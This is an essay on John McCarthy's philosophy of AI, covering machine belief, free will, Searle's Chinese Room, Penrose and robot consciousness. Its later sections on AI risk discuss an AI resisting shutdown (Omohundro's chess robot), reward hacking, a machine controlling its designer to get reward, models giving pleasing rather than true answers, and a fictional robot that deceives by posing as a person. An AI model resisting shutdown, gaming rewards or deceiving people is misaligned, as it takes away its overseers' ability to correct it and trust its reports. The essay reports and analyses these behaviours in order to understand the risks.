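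McCarthy used a numerical example to show how a claim about what would have happened can depend on a theory. The theory has three quantities, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a rule *u* = f(*x*, *y*, *z*), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5. If all three quantities are 1, then *u* is 3, and within the theory it is true that *u* would be 5 if *x* were 2. In the real world, changing *x* might also change *y*, and the claim might be false. McCarthy thought the concept of a deliberate action depended on a theory in the same way. An output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different, which only makes sense in a theory that lets us change the intentions and hold everything else fixed. The concept may therefore seem to disappear when someone examines the machine's full physical state.

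The other method is the second-order structural definition. For a particular machine, one can write a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine believes sentence *p* in state *s*. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one such predicate for all machines. He proposed instead a test, β(W, M, B), for whether *B* is a good account of the beliefs of machine *M* in world *W*. The test judges a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once, by criteria such as these:

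- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, and are as consistent as possible.
- New beliefs come from observation, communication or plausible inference.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- What the machine asserts is among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- The account ascribes no more beliefs than it needs. This is why stones have none.

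For McCarthy, a machine believes *p* if every reasonably good account of its beliefs includes *p*. He compared this to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short.

McCarthy noted that one could instead ascribe to the thermostat a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and that it was not clear which account was better. His method gives firmer answers as behavior becomes richer. A thermostat's behavior is very simple, so the method settles little in the example he used to make ascription clear.

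### Searle and the Chinese Room

The Berkeley philosopher John Searle thought that a theory of mind should explain how things with minds differ from things without them, and that a theory granting beliefs to thermostats failed to do this. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) accepted that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he regarded this as a metaphor. Because tools serve our purposes, he thought, we naturally talk as if the purposes were theirs. He wrote that, in the literal sense, a programmed computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, "namely, exactly nothing".

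Searle's argument for this was the Chinese Room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, which he identifies only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions about them, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding.

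Some of Searle's Berkeley colleagues answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy 1980), McCarthy called the man in Searle's Chinese room Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Jekyll may know Chinese even though Hyde does not. Computers often work this way, with one program carrying out the instructions of another. In the later version of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) similarly said that a program may understand things even if the computer that runs it does not.

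In discussing thermostats, McCarthy denied ascribing beliefs to all machinery. He imagined telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The child learns something true by using ideas he or she already has about people. Searle could agree that the remark is useful and still call it a metaphor, so the example doesn't settle their disagreement.

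The two men argued again after Searle restated his case in *Scientific American* in January 1990. Searle added that the man could just as well interpret the symbols as moves in a chess game, and that an onlooker could take them for stock-market predictions. In a letter to the magazine, McCarthy (1990) objected that this is an empirical claim, and false for texts of any substantial length. In his drafts of the *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he explained that a simple substitution cipher in English usually has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. If someone decides that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM every time it appears, and the reinterpretation soon stops making sense. The same applies when a scientist matches a program's internal states to beliefs and goals. McCarthy thought a second, very different match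 was about as likely as all the air in a room collecting at one end.

McCarthy was right about long texts, but this doesn't answer the original argument. Even if a coded letter has only one solution, the paper it is written on understands nothing. McCarthy's distinction between the man and the process does show that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "the man doesn't understand", but it gives no positive reason to think that the process understands. Searle had already complained that the systems reply merely asserts that the system understands. McCarthy himself said only that Jekyll understands Chinese if the process meets "certain other conditions for understanding", which he didn't list.

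In one draft McCarthy called it "optional" to say that such a system really has its beliefs, but added that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other. He also noted that no program could yet hold a sensible general conversation. By 2026 many programs could, in Chinese as well as English, but this did not settle the dispute, because Searle had granted from the start that a program might.

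### "I can, but I won't"

In *Free Will—Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them, and treated both as matters of degree. In his view, a car has no free will, a chess program has a minimal kind, and a human has a lot. The motto of his work on free will, "I can, but I won't", came from his daughter Sarah when she was four, and he used it to describe what a robot must be able to represent about itself.

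McCarthy worked out what a machine can do by imagining its outputs disconnected from its internal mechanism and asking what would happen if we supplied them ourselves. He applied this test to three simple deterministic machines. The second is a counter that starts at 0 and adds whatever numbers the other two send it. The first machine's rule makes it start by sending a 2, so the counter jumps to 2 and never shows 1. The first machine can still make the counter show 1, because the counter would have shown 1 if the machine had sent a 1, but its rule means that it won't. The third machine can't make the counter show 1, because the 2 from the first machine takes the counter past 1 whatever the third sends.

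Suppose a chess program can checkmate its opponent this turn, but also has a legal move that would let the opponent checkmate it. It can make either move, but it will give checkmate, and someone who traced the electronics could predict this with certainty. The program cannot use that prediction to choose, because working out what it will do is the same as choosing, so it has to treat both moves as open while it searches.

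McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, which he revised until 2005, reduced the idea to two stages. The agent works out its possible actions and their consequences, then takes the action whose consequences it prefers. For two actions, in the notation of the situation calculus, the rule is:

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

If one action leaves "greedy John" with $2 million and another with $1 million, and he prefers more money, it follows that he will take the first. His choice is determined, but he makes it using a theory in which he can take either action.

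In McCarthy's view, free will depends on structure as well as behavior. A tic-tac-toe program that compares moves has free will, but one that plays identically by looking up every position in a table does not. A thermostat has beliefs but no free will, because it reacts directly to the temperature. McCarthy also doubted that most animals have free will, and he proposed a test for apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right to send a prize through six baffles, which deflect it toward the ape or toward a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If practice on 32 of them lets the ape succeed on the other 32 without more trial and error, it is probably predicting where the prize will go.

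Incompatibilists hold that nobody is free if earlier events fully determine what they do. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2005) argued that a chess program seems to have options, but its code determines which one it "chooses", and that a good definition of free will should exclude determined behavior. Why Evolution Is True's *A reader asks a question about free will* (2013) argued that if responding to circumstances is enough for freedom, a thermostat may be free, and that a defender of free will who denies this must draw an arbitrary line somewhere between thermostats and people.

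McCarthy could answer the second complaint, because he drew his line where a system begins to compare the consequences of its actions, and researchers can look for that. He had less of an answer to the first. His test for "can" disconnects the causes that fix the choice, which incompatibilists refuse to do. They ask whether the program could have moved differently with the same code in the same position, and it could not.

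McCarthy knew that his account of free will would not satisfy everyone, and he did not much mind. He offered the phrase "imitation free will" to anyone who objected on philosophical grounds to calling it real, and said he would not try to console people who found determinism distressing. He pointed out that East Germany had denied its citizens choices, not the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. He also left praise and blame out of his theory, although much of the traditional dispute is about responsibility.

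### Knowing what one doesn't know

McCarthy treated a robot's consciousness as the part of its memory that would hold the sentences it is currently using to reason. As new sentences arrived, old ones would drop back into general memory. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) defined consciousness of self as a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. A robot would need to observe its goals and intentions, remember how it came to its beliefs, and answer questions such as "Why don't I believe *p*?"

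One of his examples is a robot that needs someone's telephone number. If the robot has the number in memory or can deduce it, it can easily establish that it knows the number. It is harder for the robot to establish that it doesn't know the number and should stop thinking and look it up. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so to show that any sentence does not follow from its knowledge, the robot would have to show that its knowledge is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy's solution was to have the robot establish only that, if its knowledge is consistent, the number doesn't follow from it.

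### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's work to argue that no computer could match a human mind. For whatever axioms a robot uses for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true if the axioms are sound, but that the robot cannot prove from them. Penrose argued that a human can see that the sentence is true, so human understanding must go beyond any program. He concluded that explaining the mind would take new physics.

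In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, McCarthy (1995) replied that a program can carry out Gödel's construction too. It can apply the construction to its own axioms, add the new sentence and continue with a stronger system. Penrose's side can then do the same to that system, and the contest continues through infinitely many stages. After that, the winner depends on technical questions about how each side names the stages and proves that the names make sense. McCarthy found it implausible that human thought in general depended on any of this.

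He also accused Penrose of using methods that Penrose denied to the machine. Penrose reasons about theories in general, and he reasons nonmonotonically when he prefers the simplest explanation of what he sees. A program limited to deduction from one set of axioms can do neither, but programs don't have to be limited that way. This reply is strong because it removes the reason Penrose gave for thinking that machines can't equal people, though it doesn't prove that they can. It doesn't address conscious experience, because the Gödel argument is about what a mind can work out.

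### Moody's zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. In *Conversations with Zombies* (1994), the philosopher Todd Moody imagined a whole world of them. They would have science and mathematics much like ours, but he argued that they would never invent certain philosophical problems, such as whether you see as green what I see as red, and that human talk about consciousness would baffle them.

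In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, McCarthy (1997) answered that zombies would need at least a "pseudo-consciousness" to behave like humans. It would have all the observable qualities of human consciousness, including whatever a zombie could report about its own mind. He also found Moody inconsistent, because Moody's zombies behave like humans at first but later express puzzlement about consciousness. McCarthy argued that a proper zombie would act as if it understood the subject as well as Moody does.

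The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, since Moody concluded that a zombie culture would not behave quite like ours. McCarthy's account of self-observation is a better argument. A being that could observe its internal states, but not how they arise, might well find them mysterious and start a philosophy of mind.

None of this shows that such a being would feel anything. In a 2002 version of his paper on robot consciousness, McCarthy wrote that if the believers in qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are right, robots apparently "won't need them to exhibit any behavior exhibited by humans", which is close to the idea Moody started from. McCarthy set aside the question of subjective experience. That was reasonable for someone designing a robot to do a job, but it leaves open whether the robot would experience anything.

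Moody allowed that zombies who grew up among us might become fluent in our talk about consciousness. Language models similarly learn this talk from human writing, so by Moody's argument their remarks about their own experience are weak evidence that they have any. With McCarthy's approach, researchers can investigate the more definite question of whether a model's report about itself depends on access to its own state or only repeats what people tend to write, although a model that passed this test could still be a zombie in Moody's sense.

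## Why did he think the dangers of AI were manageable, and was he right?

McCarthy thought that people could keep advanced AI under control if they understood how it worked and did not give it human motives. He expected more trouble from people who misused it than from the machines themselves. He was dismissive about robots that crave power, but he treated control as an unsolved research problem and warned that one way of building AI might be dangerous. The AI of 2026 was built with methods much closer to that one than to his own.

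### What he wrote between 1972 and 1975

In *Robots*, a draft article for general readers, McCarthy (1972) listed six problems that robotics had to solve. The fifth was how to be sure that intelligent robots would "behave nicely" and not get notions of conquering the world, "either for themselves or for people that might like to do that". He wrote that researchers had started on all six problems but solved none.

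Two months later, in his letter to Donald Michie, he was more reassuring. He thought robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals such as freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately program the complexity of human motivation into them. He considered it easier and better to program computers to tell people how to achieve goals within constraints. With adequate safeguards, people would understand the consequences before they acted on a computer's advice. McCarthy expected AI to help them understand alternative policies much better than they did in 1972.

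In the letter, McCarthy also warned that building a system that improves itself without any human understanding the improvements "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". He gave the example of a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, for which controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. He added that existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous. He wanted researchers instead to find out what intelligence is and then program computers accordingly, which he thought was the approach most likely to succeed.

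McCarthy saw no hurry to set policy on AI. He thought that by the time people understood human-level AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about what each policy would do, and they could also ask the intelligent system itself. For him, the largest unknown was the effect on human motivation. He wondered whether people with full knowledge of the universe, limited only by physical law, would still want to occupy the galaxy. He rejected the suggestion that scientists should do without AI, as mountaineers do without helicopters, because humanity had too many urgent problems to give up anything that might help.

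In the 1975 version of his memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that it would be possible to stop AI from getting out of hand "if people want to do so". He thought AI was less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology, because nobody would gain from an uncontrollable AI, even in a conflict. He considered the main danger to be "its successful use by the bad guys". He saw little that anyone could or should do about control yet, because he expected the technology for it to come from a better understanding of intelligence.

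### Robots without human emotions

McCarthy returned to motives in his 1995 paper *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued in 1981 that sufficiently intelligent robots would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours, but McCarthy thought that giving robots such emotions would take a special effort, separate from making them intelligent. Technosexualities' 2011 blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* reprints the paper's section on emotions.

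He based this on a theory of what emotions do. People reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the time. Because this reasoning is nonmonotonic, they may reach a conclusion that they would have avoided with a few more ideas in mind. Emotions influence which ideas come to mind. Anger, for instance, brings up ideas about its target and how to attack it. McCarthy suggested that hormones open gates to whole classes of beliefs. When a paranoid man takes his medicine, he may stop believing that the CIA is following him, then believe it again when he goes off the medicine. Although his blood chemistry can't contain a theory about the CIA, it can let in ideas about threats that are stored in his brain.

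An engineer could copy this mechanism by giving a robot a variable for its level of fear and letting the variable control which sentences enter short-term memory. McCarthy advised against it. He thought that if designers wanted a robot to react against harmful people, they should make that one of its goals and rank it with the others.

McCarthy also worried that a robot's subgoals could take over from the goals they were meant to serve. Something similar happens in children, who learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and these ideas can become independent of that purpose. He worried too that people would start to treat robots as persons if the robots looked sad, bored or angry, and wrote that "human society is complicated enough already."

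*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004) turns this advice into a short story. Its late-21st-century household robots follow a "not-a-person principle". They look like giant metal spiders, have slightly repellent voices and do not speak to children under eight. One of them, R781, works for Eliza Rambo, an addict who neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. When R781 tells her that Travis will die without human love, she tells the robot to love him.

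R781 can't love, so it calculates whether to pretend. Its program gives the death of the baby, Travis, a value of −0.883. Telling the authorities anything about its owner has a value of −1.02 because of lobbying by privacy advocates, so reporting her counts as worse than letting him die. Letting a person believe that a robot is a person has a value of −0.900, but the robot calculates that pretending to love Travis, and so saving his life, has a value of 0.902. It decides to pretend, by a margin of 0.002. It wraps itself in a blanket, gives itself a face like a Barbie doll's and speaks in a motherly voice, and Travis drinks from his bottle.

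Eliza throws out both R781 and Travis. Police gather in the street while seven billion people watch remotely. The manufacturer, Robot Central, downloads the record of R781's reasoning and finds no malfunction, though raising one coefficient by 0.05 would prevent a repeat. A humanities professor suggests that the robot may really love Travis, but the computer scientists reply that any baby with the same numbers would have received the same care. Robot Central warns that R781 will "drop the baby like a hot potato" once it computes that he can survive without it. A committee and most of the viewers therefore vote to order it to continue. Eliza goes through rehabilitation, marries her lawyer and takes Travis back. Five years later the law permits child-care robots, and many children become more attached to them than to their parents.

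R781 has no desires of its own. The trouble comes from a neglectful owner, badly chosen laws and the public's wish to see the robot as a person. The head of Robot Central follows the rule McCarthy had suggested to Michie and never asks an AI system what to do, only what would happen if he took each available action. But McCarthy made control look easy by inventing a robot whose reasons anyone could read and whose behavior an engineer could correct by changing one number.

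### The quarrel with Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that understanding AI would not settle whether people should use it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain tasks, even if they are able to. Lederberg (1976), a Stanford geneticist who reviewed the book, noted that Weizenbaum wrote it after people had responded to one of his programs as if it were an empathic companion. McCarthy attacked the book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book".

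Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, listed the five main points that McCarthy claimed to find in the book:

1. Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.
2. There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do.
3. Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life.
4. Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge.
5. Certain people and institutions are bad.

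McCarthy also blamed "new left" ideology and a struggle over academic appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum called the charge about appointments "bizarre and absurd".

Weizenbaum answered that McCarthy, in his first point, had mistaken a claim about the kind of intelligence a computer could have for a claim about the amount. Weizenbaum had written that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that because a computer would learn about the world through different experiences from a person's, its intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs.

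They disagreed more directly about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with treatment by a machine if it cured people. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* recounts that his laboratory housed such a project, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's Doctor program. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. This is a fair objection to a narrow measure of success, since a patient's symptoms might improve while his view of himself got worse. But Weizenbaum predicted that computer therapy would *necessarily* have this effect, and he gave no evidence for it.

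Weizenbaum misread McCarthy too. Weizenbaum had written that people with a secure sense of their own identity don't need to ask others how to act, meaning that they need no moral experts. McCarthy called this menacing because somebody would have to apply it to particular cases, and he expected priests to gather around any such source of authority. Weizenbaum took the objection as a sign of McCarthy's "preoccupation with power", but McCarthy was worried about who would hold that power.

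Lederberg was more measured than either of them. He thought Weizenbaum's case against machine creativity was mostly a statement of faith, but he accepted that compassion and judgment may require a lifetime of being human. He also doubted that anyone could reliably identify dangerous innovations. Speech recognition, for example, might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from transcription. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his.

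McCarthy's impatience with Weizenbaum fits his wider optimism about technology. He wrote on his home page that many people, including many scientists, mistakenly believed human progress was unsustainable, and he offered a set of pages giving the scientific case that it was sustainable. His daughter Susan told Stanford Engineering that he called his philosophy "radical optimism", meaning that everything would be OK "even if people don't take my advice". He was more guarded about AI because he thought a good outcome depended on people wanting control and understanding what they had built.

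### Motives that nobody programmed

The best-known objection to McCarthy's view of machine motives came from Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). They argued that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources, keep its goal unchanged and avoid being switched off, because all of these help it reach the goal. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so unless its designers take precautions it will resist, even if nobody programmed it to value its life.

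McCarthy knew that goals produce further goals. In his story, R781 explains on television that robots have only wants that are secondary to the goals their makers gave them. But his 1995 warning was about a subgoal that no longer serves its original purpose, whereas Omohundro's robot resists because doing so still serves its goal of playing chess. Similarly, R781 breaks the rule against posing as a person because another value outweighs the rule. McCarthy happened to choose a case in which most readers would be glad that it did.

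The objection is strongest for a machine that acts in the world and plans well ahead. It is weaker against the kind McCarthy recommended, which only predicts the results of actions people might take. But developers also built agents, because customers often want a job done rather than advice on how to do it. Even for agents, the argument establishes only a pressure toward self-protection, which other goals and restrictions might outweigh, so a capable machine won't necessarily try to take over.

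Language models undermine his belief that human-like motives would take special effort. They learn from human writing, in which people fear death, resent orders and seek power, so they can imitate these motives without anyone programming each one. Developers have to work to control which of them affect a model's behavior. His advice about appearances has held up better. People treated Weizenbaum's simple program as a companion, and modern systems are much more convincing.

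### The reward button

McCarthy's remark about the designer and the button anticipated what researchers now call reward hacking, in which a trained system gets its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Developers in 2026 trained language models partly by rewarding answers that people approved or that passed automatic tests. A model can earn that reward by doing the task well or by exploiting a weakness in the test.

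Exploiting a weak test is far less extreme than controlling a designer, but both fit McCarthy's underlying point that a capable system may find an easier way to succeed than doing what people want.

The reward remark also weakens one of McCarthy's reassurances. He proposed asking an intelligent system what the consequences of different policies for using it would be. If its training rewarded answers that people liked, it might give pleasing answers instead of true ones. His proposal is much safer with a machine whose reasoning people can check.

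### Building without understanding

McCarthy assumed that people would understand intelligence by the time they could produce it, but they did not. The developers of a neural network choose its design, data and training method, but training sets billions of numbers that no person chose individually. Such a network is closer to the self-improving system of the 1972 letter than to logical AI, although people still design the training and decide what to reward. Much of McCarthy's reassurance therefore does not apply to it.

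In the story, Robot Central could read the record of R781's reasoning to find out why the robot had posed as a mother. Researchers in 2026 had no equally dependable record of a large neural network's reasoning.

Lederberg had anticipated this situation better than McCarthy. In the review he sent McCarthy in March 1976, he predicted that some complex problems would need programs that grew beyond what their programmers had written in detail. People might then solve problems without understanding them. He warned against trusting such a program just because its designers had been clever, and called it an experiment "to be validated only by experience". This is good advice for neural networks, although tests can reveal failures only in the situations someone thinks to try.

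Waiting to make policy was reasonable in 1972, when people couldn't have written useful rules for systems that nobody knew how to build. It was harder to reconcile with McCarthy's belief that machines would surpass human level soon after reaching it. If he was right, people might have only a few years between learning how to produce human-level AI and having to control something well beyond it.

### Who would build an uncontrollable machine?

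McCarthy was right that nobody gains from an AI that nobody can control. But a developer usually has to choose between releasing a system that it can probably control and spending longer making sure while a rival gets ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each accept a 5% chance of losing control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. McCarthy's argument depends on every developer succeeding at control, but he gave reasons only for thinking that they would all want to.

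He was more convincing about the danger from "the bad guys". Better control does not remove it, because a perfectly obedient machine would be as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. His comparison with nuclear and biological technology is less convincing. He treated AI as a separate and lesser danger in a conflict, but an AI that could do any intellectual task a human can could also help its owner design nuclear or biological weapons.
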